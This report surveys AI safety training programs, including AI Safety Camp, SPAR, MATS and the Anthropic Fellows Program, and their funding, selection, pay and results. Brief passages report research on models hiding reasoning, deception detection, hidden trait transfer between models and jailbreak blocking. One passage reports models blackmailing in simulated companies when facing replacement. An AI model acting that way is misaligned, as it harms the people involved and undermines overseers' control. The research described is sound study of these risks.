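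James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, expected research projects to be more effective for people who had already learned the material, but he doubted that enough people would manage to learn it on their own. He pointed out that many programs already offer research and relatively few teach engineering. Another commenter thought that people trying four unfamiliar research areas in four weeks would lose hours to software problems and need teaching assistants anyway. Agarwal accepted that ARENA was better than no program and that the comparison with research projects was hard to measure. Nobody in the exchange had data comparing the two.

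Universities also differ on whether students should use AI coding tools. Northeastern University's *Policy on use of AI* (2025) let students on a software course use autocomplete for their early assignments, but Northeastern University (2026) forbids autocomplete too. At the Australian National University, a course built around team projects has encouraged AI coding tools since 2026. The policies may differ because of what each course aims to teach, and ARENA's exercises are closer to Northeastern's early assignments than to the team projects.

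ARENA's position is unclear. It tells applicants that the first week will cover how to speed up their learning with GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old models. The summer 2026 participants most often asked for new material on agentic coding (handing programming tasks to AI agents), red teaming, scalable oversight and AI control. ARENA said it would weigh these requests against its existing commitments.

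None of its four reports sets a rule on AI help with the exercises or records how much participants used. A participant who rates their ability to build a PPO agent at 8 might therefore mean either that they could do it alone or with AI help.

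## Part-time research projects and hackathons

People who cannot leave a job or a degree for a bootcamp can try research in their spare time. In AI Safety Camp and SPAR, both online, small teams work on a research question for a few months, while a hackathon takes a weekend.

### How AI Safety Camp works

The camp's projects now come from volunteers called research leads. A lead needs an idea and some research experience, such as a year of a doctorate or an earlier safety program, and must work on the project at least ten hours a week. According to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024), leads apply in September and staff help them improve their proposals in October. The camp publishes the accepted projects in November, and anyone can apply to join a team. The leads interview applicants in December, and the teams work from mid-January to mid-April. Staff comment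 on every proposal, and this work limits the size of the camp more than anything else.

AI Safety Camp's staff used to choose the participants, but they often could not tell whether someone suited a project that needed unusual skills. Project leads now choose instead, and the camp argued that a lead usually knows whom they want to work with for three months. The arrangement also needs few senior researchers. Leads can be unknown in the field, and they get help with their own projects.

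Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, did not expect project leads to be mentors. She thought planning and running one project was much easier than guiding someone's development as a researcher. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an outsider's view from 2022, described participants as skilled and already convinced that AI safety matters, but short of research experience.

### From hostels to a large online program

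The second camp kept the format of the first, with seven weeks of online preparation before ten days together near Prague. The fourth was planned for Toronto in 2020, but the pandemic forced it online. The main program has stayed online since, except for an invitation-only retreat for 11 people in October 2022.

The table uses AI Safety Camp's own statistics. From 2023, the number who joined excludes research leads, and the organisers reworded the satisfaction question in 2020.

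| Dates | Place | Applicants | Joined | Teams | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2018 | Near Prague | 57 | 27 | 10 | 4.76 |
| Apr–May 2019 | Madrid | 69 | 28 | 9 | 4.46 |
| May 2020 | Online | 36 | 24 | 6 | 3.83 |
| Jan–May 2021 | Online | 39 | 22 | 12 | 4.16 |
| Jan–June 2022 | Online | 229 | 45 | 13 | 4.16 |
| Jan–June 2023 | Online | 219 | 65 | 16 | 3.88 |
| Jan–Apr 2024 | Online | 240 | 122 | 29 | 4.05 |
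| Jan–Apr 2025 | Online | 418 | 156 | 31 | n/a |

Applications jumped in 2022, when mentors chose the topics. The number of places grew most after research leads took over from mentors. Online participants have been somewhat less satisfied than in-person participants were, though the comparison is rough because the question was reworded.

### The funding crisis of 2024

In January 2024, AI Safety Camp announced that its ninth edition might be its last. It had just started 130 participants on 26 projects, and later raised the participant total to 159. Linsefors and her co-organiser, Remmelt Ellen, were unpaid and said they could not afford to volunteer again.

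The camp had relied on a few funders. By July 2022 the Future Fund had given it $290,000, Effective Altruism Funds $180,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $130,000, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*. When FTX collapsed, the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to give it back. In June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator left. They still had $99,000, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund had set it aside for participants' stipends.

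A former participant who had gone on to work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave €5,000. Five others pledged $7,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, to be refunded unless pledges reached $28,000. The camp eventually raised about $65,500 there, enough to pay the two organisers for a tenth edition.

AI Safety Camp gave several reasons for its funding shortage. Fewer funders remained after FTX collapsed, and the organisers had spent little time explaining their work to them. Ellen also thought his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped. He and Linsefors were unwilling to choose research topics to please a funder, and an evaluator for two other funds had told them he was not very interested in most of their projects.

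### The argument about project quality

That evaluator, Oliver Habryka, explained his doubts in a public comment on the appeal. He had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported it before. He wrote that almost none of the research directions or leads for the next online camp, probably the 2023 one, excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few, so he recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but the leads seemed to him markedly weaker than before, so he no longer considered the camp's past success a good guide.

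Another critic pointed out that all but two of the papers then on the camp's list dated from 2021 or earlier, and that neither of the recent ones had appeared at a top conference. He also questioned whether Ellen could tell good research from bad, because Ellen kept promoting an argument, dismissed by other researchers, that advanced AI cannot be controlled.

A former participant replied that the list had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen. That is about one for every nine of the 74 teams in the first eight camps. Linsefors said the list missed most of the camp's benefit, because alumni went on to publish elsewhere and the camp existed mainly to teach people by having them do research. She and Ellen accepted projects separately. She took most of those that had a reasonable plan and an explanation of how the work could reduce risk, partly because she thought the solution to alignment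 might be something nobody had thought of yet.

She also responded to the claim that stronger programs such as MATS already took the best people. She argued that this would make the camp pointless only if nobody but the best people mattered and MATS recognised all of them. Some camp participants had later got into MATS, which suggests that its selectors miss some people or assess them too early. This supports taking less proven participants, but it doesn't address Habryka's complaint, which was about the projects they would spend three months on.

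Participants' ratings partly support his view of 2023. Asked how likely they were to recommend the camp, they gave an average of 8.7 out of 10 in 2022, 7.6 in 2023 and 8.3 in 2024. But only 34 people answered in 2023, and newcomers may enjoy a project without being able to judge whether it matters.

Chris Leong, a former project lead at AI Safety Camp who donated to it, argued on its 2025 funding page that a weak project can still teach someone to run an experiment, but may also teach them to pursue unproductive questions. He thought the camp expected too much of newcomers when it left them to judge the projects, and that stricter selection would help them learn what makes research useful. Linsefors replied that a sensible account of a project's impact was already one of the main criteria.

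AI Safety Camp paid for an outside evaluation. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, and an early result put the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Arb had ties to the camp, which lists it among the organisations that grew out of camp conversations.

### The camp in 2025 and 2026

AI Safety Camp (2025) reported mixed results from its 2025 camp. One team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation marks to process a sentence, and submitted a paper to a major conference. Another spent about six weeks testing whether simple classifiers could detect deception from a model's internal activity, submitted its work to a workshop and continued its experiments. A team of 23 people studying how transformers handle numerical data had only preliminary results by the end. Some projects involved no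 research. One team handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week and talked to thousands of people about the dangers of AI.

In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for up to $300,000 for the next camp and raised $45,115. That was enough to pay two organisers but not the stipends of $1,000 to $1,500 that the camp offers when it has the money. The eleventh camp ran from January to April 2026. By then, Linsefors had gone back to research and Robert Kralisch had taken over the technical projects.

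Selection became somewhat stricter. For the 2024 camp, the organisers rejected a fifth of proposals outside Ellen's area, stopping or slowing AI development. For 2026, Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 proposals, according to AI Safety Camp. Ellen's projects doubled to ten, which will not reassure donors who dislike that aim. One donor gave only a small sum in 2025, partly because he thought such campaigns were polarising.

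In early 2026 the organisers of AI Safety Camp were raising money for a twelfth camp. They needed $126,000 for basic costs, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations until the end of March. They also promised to examine the assumptions behind each proposal more rigorously, much as critics had asked.

### SPAR

At SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, mentors, who are often established in the field, post project descriptions, and prospective mentees apply to the ones they like. One project lead from AI Safety Camp's 2024 edition thought he would have been too inexperienced to lead a project at SPAR, whereas the camp had judged him mainly on his idea.

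SPAR's *Research Projects* listed 137 projects for spring 2026. The mentors included staff of Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and the policy research organisation RAND, along with professors, doctoral students and independent researchers. Many projects were on interpretability or evaluations, but others dealt with screening orders for synthetic DNA, legal personhood for AI systems and monitoring chip factories under an international agreement.

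Some project descriptions already contained most of an experiment. One mentor wanted to know whether models that hide their reasoning when told to are being deceptive or just following instructions. His mentees would give models identical instructions to hide something, varying whether the hidden content was harmful. If models obeyed less often when it was harmful, that would suggest a real reluctance to do harm. If they obeyed equally often, a model that seemed safer might only be worse at following directions. Mentees on such a project learn to carry out a good design but get less practice in devising one.

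SPAR mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week and present their results at an online Demo Day, which awarded $7,000 in prizes last year. It has accepted about 300 people in a single round, roughly three times as many as MATS. SPAR provides no housing, offices or stipends, so each additional participant adds little cost. Paying 200 more people MATS's stipend of $1,250 a week would cost $3 million over 12 weeks, not counting housing. Remote work also widens the choice of mentors, since researchers can supervise projects without leaving their job or city.

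A mentee who works ten hours a week for 12 weeks does 120 hours of research, compared with about 480 in a full-time fellowship of the same length. Mentors' time is also limited. In spring 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI and Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, each offered at least three projects. A mentee who gets stuck may have to wait for the next call, with no colleagues nearby to ask. Unpaid mentees can easily drop out when exams or work deadlines come up.

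SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* claims that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. Preprints don't need a reviewer's approval, and a project can produce one after some of its mentees have left, so the claim is weak evidence of an individual mentee's chance of finishing. The average SPAR participant probably produces less valuable research than the average MATS fellow, though some of that gap would come from whom each program admits.

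### Hackathons and research sprints

A hackathon, or research sprint, takes only a few days. Apart Research, a nonprofit, has run them since 2022, online and at local sites around the world. Participants hear an opening talk on the weekend's theme, form teams and hand in a short report on Sunday. Researchers in the field judge the reports. The best teams can win money and an invitation to a part-time remote fellowship, in which Apart helps them turn their idea into a paper.

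At an Apart hackathon on interpretability in January 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo studied how GPT-2 predicts "an" instead of "a". The correct article depends on the next word, which the model has not yet generated. They gave it sentences about picking fruit from an apple tree or a pear tree, and used activation patching, the method from ARENA's exercise on Anna and Tom, to find which components mattered. A single neuron near the end of the network was crucial for predicting "an". They posted the result online in February.

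Neo then broadened the work with two other researchers and support from Apart. They looked for more neurons that predict one particular word, and studied which attention heads detect the context and activate such a neuron. The question and the first piece of evidence came from the hackathon weekend, but most of the work came afterwards. The paper appeared at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, in late 2024, almost two years after the hackathon.

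Few entries get that far. Most go no further than the short report the team submitted on Sunday, and Apart afterwards helps only the teams it invites. AI Safety Camp's teams had months to work, yet the camp's list included only one paper for every nine teams.

### What a part-time project can test

Part-time projects are a good way to find out whether someone likes the work enough to continue. Of the 122 team members who joined the 2024 camp, 108 seem to have stayed until the end, although five projects were cancelled. That is a high retention rate for online volunteers. It helped that leads had chosen them in interviews and that teammates expected them at the next meeting.

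They also show whether a person can work with strangers. Participants in 2024 rated their willingness to ask a teammate for help at 4.1 out of 5, but only 2.5 for someone on another team. A newcomer to an online program may therefore get to know four or five people well and hardly meet the rest.

They are much less useful for judging whether someone can sustain research. In every online camp that surveyed them, participants rated their satisfaction with their own productivity between 3.3 and 3.5 out of 5. A poor result after three months of evening work could mean that the person lacks ability, or only that they had a full-time job. One 2025 team got stuck while training a tool to test its main hypothesis and ended by proposing how somebody else might continue. A full-time researcher would have had the next week to try again, and a supervisor could have seen how they used that time.

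## Full-time mentored research: MATS and similar fellowships

A full-time fellowship gives participants the uninterrupted weeks and regular supervision that part-time projects lack. MATS grew out of the Cambridge course in 2021. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest round so far, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The round lasted 12 weeks, and most fellows worked in Berkeley or London. MATS (2026) offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, a private room, catered meals and travel.

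LASR Labs and Pivotal, both in London, also pay people to do supervised research full-time, but they differ in teamwork and program length.

### Finding a stream and a project

MATS divides its work into broad tracks, and each track into streams. A stream is one mentor or mentoring team with its own research agenda. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for the winter 2027 round, which runs from 19 January to 10 April.

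| Track | What fellows work on | Some of the streams |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Experiments on AI models, including control, interpretability and evaluations | Anthropic, Redwood Research, Neel Nanda |
| Theory | The mathematics and philosophy of agents and safe reasoning | Alignment Research Center, Richard Ngo |
| Strategy and Forecasting | How AI development may unfold, and how fast | Civilizational Alignment, Dave Banerjee |
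| Policy and Governance | Rules and institutions for AI, and the technology to enforce them | Safe AI Forum, AVERI |
| Systems Security | Protecting the hardware and software that AI runs on | SL5 Task Force, ISL |
| Biosecurity | Preventing biological catastrophes as AI advances | SecureBio AI, Fourth Eon Biosecurity |
| Founding and Field-Building | Launching new safety organisations and programs | BlueDot Impact, Lightcone Infrastructure |

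MATS added the last two tracks in autumn 2026.

MATS first screens applicants, and those who pass choose and rank streams. Mentors then review the applications, often with interviews or practical tasks, and rank the applicants they want to work with. MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide on offers.

Fellows may not know their project when they arrive. Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations share one large stream, which opens with a session where dozens of researchers pitch ideas. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences, and they get a project and a main mentor in the second week. A stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigns the direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it. In one theory stream, the mentor and fellows discuss the mentor's current work and aim to agree on a topic by the second week.

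### Twelve weeks with a mentor

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, often gives its fellows two or three hours a week. In winter 2023–24, fellows estimated that mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each of them.

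Weekly mentor meetings set the pace of the work. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, written by a fellow who attended from January to March 2026, describes a Thursday meeting of just under an hour in which the fellow and a teammate presented the week's experiments to their two mentors and planned the next ones. They sometimes learned that a full day's work could not have succeeded. The fellow estimated that most people worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays and several more hours at weekends, though the program formally asks for 40 hours a week. This is one person's impression, and people in quieter streams may have worked less.

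Fellows also learn to spend money on computing. The same fellow at first left experiments running overnight, then realised that 32 processors running for half an hour cost the same as two running for eight hours and gave an answer the same morning. A few fellows who trained models with reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months, which is more than most people could pay themselves. For winter 2027, MATS is offering up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical streams and up to $8,000 in the others.

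Fellows write a research plan around the middle of the program. In winter 2023–24, each plan had to name the danger from AI that motivated the work, explain how the research could reduce it, and set out a project with specific goals. Ten former fellows graded the plans and gave feedback. Many fellows later reused parts of their plans in grant applications.

The program ends with a symposium. In winter 2023–24, fellows gave ten-minute talks over two days, and the audience scored them. Fellows now present posters to an audience from the wider field.

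MATS has found it hard to fit a general education in AI safety around this work. In summer 2023 it ran four discussion sessions on the Alignment 201 course, but about a quarter of fellows attended none and only 15% attended all four. MATS reported that some mentors had told their fellows to make the course a low priority. For the next round, MATS replaced it with seven weekly discussions of strategy, such as how hard alignment is and what AI labs are doing. The median fellow went to four, and more than half wanted fewer. MATS then decided to make attendance optional.

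### Research managers

A research manager is a MATS employee who helps fellows plan their work and keep to the plan but does not usually direct the science. The role grew out of an earlier service called Scholar Support, in which fellows could book sessions on planning, productivity and careers. Its staff seldom met mentors, so if two fellows with the same mentor took the same problem to different staff members, the staff might not notice that the fellows shared it.

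In autumn 2023, MATS tried another arrangement with Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic. A staff member met each of his fellows every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing they needed and whether they had feedback for him. Perez then received a written summary. He said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS adopted this arrangement for most streams that winter.

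In *About my Job*, a manager who worked in London in 2025 described meeting each fellow for about 30 minutes a week and spending roughly an hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts or tidying notes for the mentor. The manager also helped fellows work out what to ask their mentors. The manager did not always need technical knowledge of a project, because general questions about priorities and collaborators could be useful. But the manager found it hard to push back, and warned that too much support and too little criticism early on can leave a fellow running uninformative experiments.

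MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows and mentors whether they would recommend research management. Fellows gave an average rating of 7.9 out of 10 and mentors 7.7. The median fellow valued all the meetings together at $1,000 and the median mentor at $3,000. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have done the research manager's job better. One experienced researcher who worked alone saw little use for the meetings except for help with the research plan. Of the mentors who had a manager, 40% suggested the manager could have more research experience.

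The estimates of time saved are less convincing. The median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more because of research management, which would equal about 40 hours over ten weeks of full-time work. In response to a differently worded question, the median fellow reported gaining only ten productive hours. MATS considered the two questions roughly equivalent, so at least one set of answers must be far off.

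Research management also has a drawback that Scholar Support avoided. Mentors help decide whether a fellow can stay on, so fellows may be reluctant to tell them about problems. Scholar Support deliberately kept what fellows told it from the people who evaluated them, whereas a research manager reports to the mentor. MATS planned to share information only with the fellow's consent, and the London manager left out anything sensitive, but these safeguards work only as long as fellows trust the manager's discretion.

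### Staying on

Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, during which they continue their research with more independence. MATS accepts roughly 80% of extension applicants, and about 75% of all fellows continue, so nearly everyone seems to apply. In the winter 2027 round, the extension pays $7,680 a month, compared with $6,400 during the main program.

Decisions depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work fellows submitted during the first 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Program Coordinator, Main Program* (2026), a committee also gives its views, and senior staff make the decisions.

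Fellows also used to need outside funding for the extension. When MATS selected fellows for the extension that began in April 2024, it considered whether they had won a grant, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, because a grant showed that someone outside the program had judged the research worthwhile. It accepted 36 of 50 applicants. MATS now pays for the extension itself, so fellows don't have to apply twice, but MATS no longer gets that independent opinion.

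### The chain of trust

MATS supports research in too many areas for its staff to judge all of it themselves, so they rely on what they call a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisors, advisors help choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects.

In summer 2023, MATS's executive team chose the mentors itself and turned away only about two people who had expressed interest. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS planned to take only 80. To help choose among the applicants, staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited 30 and recruited 12. The advisors came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most rated only the mentor applicants whose work they knew, and the median applicant had four reviews.

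MATS generally accepted mentor applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that the advisors shared certain biases. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to advisors who specialised in them. The ratings influenced how many fellows each mentor got. For returning mentors, MATS also considered ratings from research managers and former fellows.

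The weakness is that staff often cannot assess the research themselves and depend on others to judge it. If advisors overrate a fashionable line of work, staff cannot tell those ratings from deserved ones. Averaging several reviews can correct for one person's mistake but not for a mistake that most experts share. Former fellows can report a careless mentor, but they are usually newer to the field than the mentor and poorly placed to judge whether the whole agenda is misguided.

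Outsiders cannot check the judgments either. MATS published how many advisors worked in each field but did not name them or explain its decisions about particular applicants. One commenter replied that readers learn very little from such totals and that MATS should name the advisors so that someone would be accountable. MATS could name them without revealing what each said about particular applicants, though some advisors might then decline to take part.

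MATS said in 2023 that its choice of mentors also depended partly on funders' preferences. It said it largely agreed with those preferences but wanted more varied funding to support more speculative research.

Mentors have also lost some of their control over who gets in. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an analysis of MATS's admissions, reports that each stream reviewed its own applicants in the seventh and eighth rounds. MATS added some central review in the ninth and made the process fully central in the tenth, in summer 2026. In the winter 2027 round, mentors see only applicants who have passed MATS's screening. This saves mentors time, but it may screen out people whom a mentor with unusual preferences would have picked.

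### Who proposes the project

Every fellowship has to decide how much control to give mentors, how long fellows stay and how much to pay them. MATS has changed many of these choices between rounds and surveyed fellows and mentors about the results.

In winter 2023–24, mentors most often shaped projects with their fellows, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. A project proposed by the mentor saves time and is more likely to address something the field needs. One fellow thought their research would have been much less valuable without their mentor's advice on direction. Another enjoyed the freedom of having a hands-off mentor but would have liked more involvement.

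Fellows who are given a project may not learn to find a research question themselves. A commenter on MATS's summer 2023 report pointed out that someone could produce excellent work from a ready-made project without learning how to form ideas or choose between directions. For this reason, some MATS mentors discourage fellows from concentrating on results and encourage them to change direction often to improve their judgment.

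Fellows who look for their own idea have less time to carry it out. One winter 2026 fellow's team spent about five of its 12 weeks exploring ideas and running small trial experiments, whereas most teams seemed to settle on a project within two weeks. The fellow enjoyed the exploration but had only about seven weeks left for the main work.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives fellows more freedom. Participants in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* spend three months in London on a project of their choice. Policy research often needs little more than reading, interviews and writing, so changing topic in the third week sets fellows back less than it would in a project that depends on a mentor's code and data.

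### Alone or in a team

Most MATS fellows have their own project, though some collaborate within a stream. LASR Labs puts people in teams of three or four, and each team writes one paper with a supervisor over 13 weeks. A team of four has 52 person-weeks for its paper, while a MATS fellow working alone has 12. The supervisor can also advise the whole team in one meeting. LASR Labs recommends the program to people who like teamwork and "group accountability".

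But an employer learns less about each person from a four-author paper, and a team member may spend most of the program on one part of the work. Teams also fall out, and one MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 credited their research manager with resolving major problems in the group.

In practice the two models overlap. MATS mentors have each been taking on more fellows. The median fellow shared a mentor with one other person in summer 2024 and with two in winter 2024–25. Fellows who share a mentor don't always share a project, but they do have someone nearby who understands their work.

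### Nine weeks or longer

The table shows how the length and pay of MATS have changed. The hourly rates are based on a 40-hour week and four-week months, the same basis MATS used for its winter 2023–24 rate.

| Round | Length | Stipend | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 8 weeks | $40 an hour | $40 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks | $4,800 a month | $30 |
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $31.25 |
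| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $31.25 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | $40 |

Pivotal runs for nine weeks. Its mentors come from organisations such as Google DeepMind, GovAI and Redwood Research, and most of its fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. Short programs fit into a university summer break, and employees can more easily get leave for them. They also let organisers support more people. MATS's ten-week autumn round was part of a move from two rounds a year to three.

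Fellows' experience at MATS suggests that nine or ten weeks is too short to finish most empirical work. MATS found that fellows who stayed on in 2024 generally felt they had only begun to build momentum after ten weeks and were far from having results strong enough to publish. Because these fellows had chosen to continue, they were more likely to have unfinished projects than those who left. Even so, both MATS and Pivotal seem to treat the first phase as a start, since most of their fellows continue afterwards.

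If a fellow and mentor turn out to be a poor match, a nine-week program wastes less time than Astra's five months.

### In person or remote

MATS strongly encourages fellows to come in person. It allows remote work case by case, depending mainly on the mentor, and for winter 2027 it reserves this option for exceptional candidates. Ten of 60 fellows were remote in summer 2023, and five of 63 took part entirely remotely the following winter. LASR Labs requires everyone to be in London.

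The best-supported reason to meet in person is to make professional contacts. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 gained five, but remote fellows reported smaller gains. Peers also mattered to the research. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the program for 38% of fellows, and half of the rest chose their peers. The winter 2026 fellow avoided two dead ends because people at dinner happened to know that other researchers were already working on the same ideas, information that was not secret but was not online.

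Attending in person can be difficult. MATS can arrange a US visa but doesn't offer visa support for its London office, and some people cannot leave their families for three months. Fellows had more choice on the 2024 extension, and about 45% worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Some who lived in the United States still preferred not to be in Berkeley.

SPAR avoids these problems by running entirely online, though its mentees do research only a few hours a week. A remote fellow could still do research full-time and meet a research manager by video. Some MATS fellows already have mentors who work outside Berkeley, and the Berkeley staff can notice problems that the mentor would miss.

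### High or low pay

MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after summer 2023, when its alumni said they would have come for less. The lowest stipend they would have accepted averaged $2,160 a month, or $3,486 excluding the 35% who would have taken part for nothing. The new rate of $4,800 a month would have been enough for 85% of the alumni surveyed, and it allowed MATS to accept about 18 more fellows with the same money.

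MATS acknowledged that the survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because of the pay. Alumni also answered knowing how much the program had helped them, which applicants cannot know when they decide. MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher, and there may have been others. Low pay is likely to deter experienced engineers and parents more than students, and MATS has repeatedly said that it wants more experienced applicants. One former fellow would have come without a stipend but thought that offering one showed the program was serious and not just for new graduates with nothing else to do.

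By winter 2027, MATS had returned to paying $40 an hour, though inflation has made that worth less than in 2023. It now competes with better-paid programs such as Astra, which may be one reason for the increase. LASR Labs pays £15,000, or about £1,150 a week. Pivotal pays £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks, or roughly £670 to £890 a week, plus £2,000 towards accommodation.

The argument for lower pay is strongest when money limits the number of places, as it did at MATS in 2023. If a program has run out of good mentors instead, paying each fellow less doesn't create more places.

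### One round or an extension

About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows have continued on funded extensions of up to six months, similar to MATS's 75%. LASR Labs plans for its teams to go from a research question to a submitted paper in 13 weeks. GovAI's research track is also a three-month placement.

A fixed end date forces fellows to choose projects they can finish and frees mentors and desks for the next group. Extensions are expensive. At the winter 2027 rate, a fellow who stays for six months receives $46,080 in stipends and one who stays for a year receives $92,160, compared with $19,200 for the main program.

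An extension gives fellows more time to finish their research. Several in the 2024 group said the extension was the only part of MATS in which they produced work that others could easily evaluate. They had fewer events and more control over their time, but they saw less of their mentors, so they relied more on research managers than they had in Berkeley.

An extension can also give people time to find the right job. The winter 2026 fellow advised against applying for jobs during the first 12 weeks, because earning a good reference from the mentor would help more. The fellow also thought the extension helped keep people from taking the first well-paid capabilities job they saw. MATS is happy for fellows to leave early if they find full-time work.

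Three of the 18 people who answered a survey about five months after the 2024 extension were unemployed, which MATS considered a partial failure on its part. Some had no backup when their first plan fell through, and others lacked the technical skills or experience that employers wanted. During the extension, a few fellows had wondered whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option. Staff proposed identifying at-risk fellows earlier and giving career coaching throughout the extension.

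## Fellowships run by AI companies

An AI company that runs its own fellowship supplies the money, the mentors and the research questions, and it may hire the fellows afterwards. The main example is the Anthropic Fellows Program. Some MATS mentors also work at AI companies, but MATS screens the applicants and pays the fellows.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

In late 2024, Anthropic announced a pilot fellowship program for 10 to 15 people and left open whether a second cohort would follow. By late 2026, according to Anthropic, more than 200 people had taken part. The program now lasts four months instead of six, and several cohorts start each year. Anthropic aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career people, but by September 2026 the University of Southern California's engineering school was recommending the program to students about to graduate (USC Viterbi, 2026).

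Applicants don't need a doctorate, a published paper or experience in machine learning. They must be fluent in Python and have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. That rules out many people whom MATS could bring to Berkeley.

Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. Fellows aim to produce a public output, usually a paper. They mostly use open models, which anyone can download, and public APIs, which let a program send questions to a company's model but give no access to its internals. A fellow can test how Claude behaves this way, but usually needs another model to study a network's internal activity. Outside researchers can repeat such work more easily than research on Anthropic's private systems.

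In one project, fellows had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model picked up the preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. This happened even when the numbers were carefully filtered, but only if both models started as copies of the same base model. Bad behaviour could spread in the same way. In another project, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict over goals, models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

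One Anthropic fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method became a key part of Anthropic's protections under ASL-3, a stricter tier of its safety rules.

Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in the United Kingdom or 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada, plus benefits. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the four-month total at a little over $65,000. MATS will pay less than half as much per week in winter 2027. Anthropic's fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing, close to what MATS offers in its technical streams.

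### How the headline figures moved

The success rates that Anthropic advertises have fallen as the program has grown. Anthropic reported on its first cohort alone, then gave figures for its previous cohorts in a posting with an application deadline of January 2026. It revised those figures in its posting for fellows starting in September 2026, and again when it invited applications for January 2027.

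| When | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| After the first cohort | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% joined full-time |
| Deadline January 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Start September 2026 | Over 80% in "one of our earlier cohorts" | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
| Start January 2027 | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined full-time |

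The figures do not all measure the same thing. Some people turn down offers, so the share who joined should be lower than the share who received offers. "Published work" may include software tools, which would make it a looser standard than producing a paper, though some people have written papers that they have not yet published.

Chance alone could explain much of the fall. If the first cohort had 15 fellows, the most that Anthropic planned for, each fellow accounted for almost seven percentage points. Twelve papers among 15 people would give 80%, which would fit a long-run rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%. Six hires would fit a long-run rate anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The later figures are well within these ranges.

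There are also reasons to expect a first cohort to do unusually well. The first mentors to volunteer are probably the keenest, and they may bring projects they have wanted to start for months. Staff can give each fellow more attention in a group of a dozen than in a group of a hundred. A company might never repeat a pilot that went badly, so the pilots that become well known are mostly those that went well.

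Hiring is harder to scale than teaching. Anthropic hired six of the 15 pilot fellows, or 40%. If 35% of 200 fellows joined, that would be 70 hires, though the real number is probably smaller because the percentage covers only past cohorts. Anthropic has therefore hired many more fellows than it did from the pilot, but a smaller share of them.

The share of fellows who have published may still rise, because a fellow who started in July 2026 would not finish until November, and papers often appear months after the work ends. The program is also two months shorter than it was, which leaves less time to finish a paper during the fellowship. Anthropic has not published results for each cohort, so people outside the company cannot tell how much each factor affects the share.

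The 35% figure covers only people who got in. Larkin's figure of about 1.6% for admissions suggests that most of the difficulty is getting admitted. Anthropic says it does not guarantee any fellow a job.

### Tracks in reinforcement learning and systems

For applicants with a deadline of January 2026, Anthropic described the program's purpose as speeding up AI safety research and developing research talent. It ran two tracks, AI safety and a security track that Anthropic described in similar terms. By April, Anthropic had dropped safety research from the statement of purpose, which now referred to "AI research and engineering talent". By September there were five tracks:

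- AI safety
- AI security
- machine learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning
- economics and policy, under the name Anthropic Institute

The last of these covers topics such as AI's effect on jobs and early warning signs of future risks, according to Business Today.

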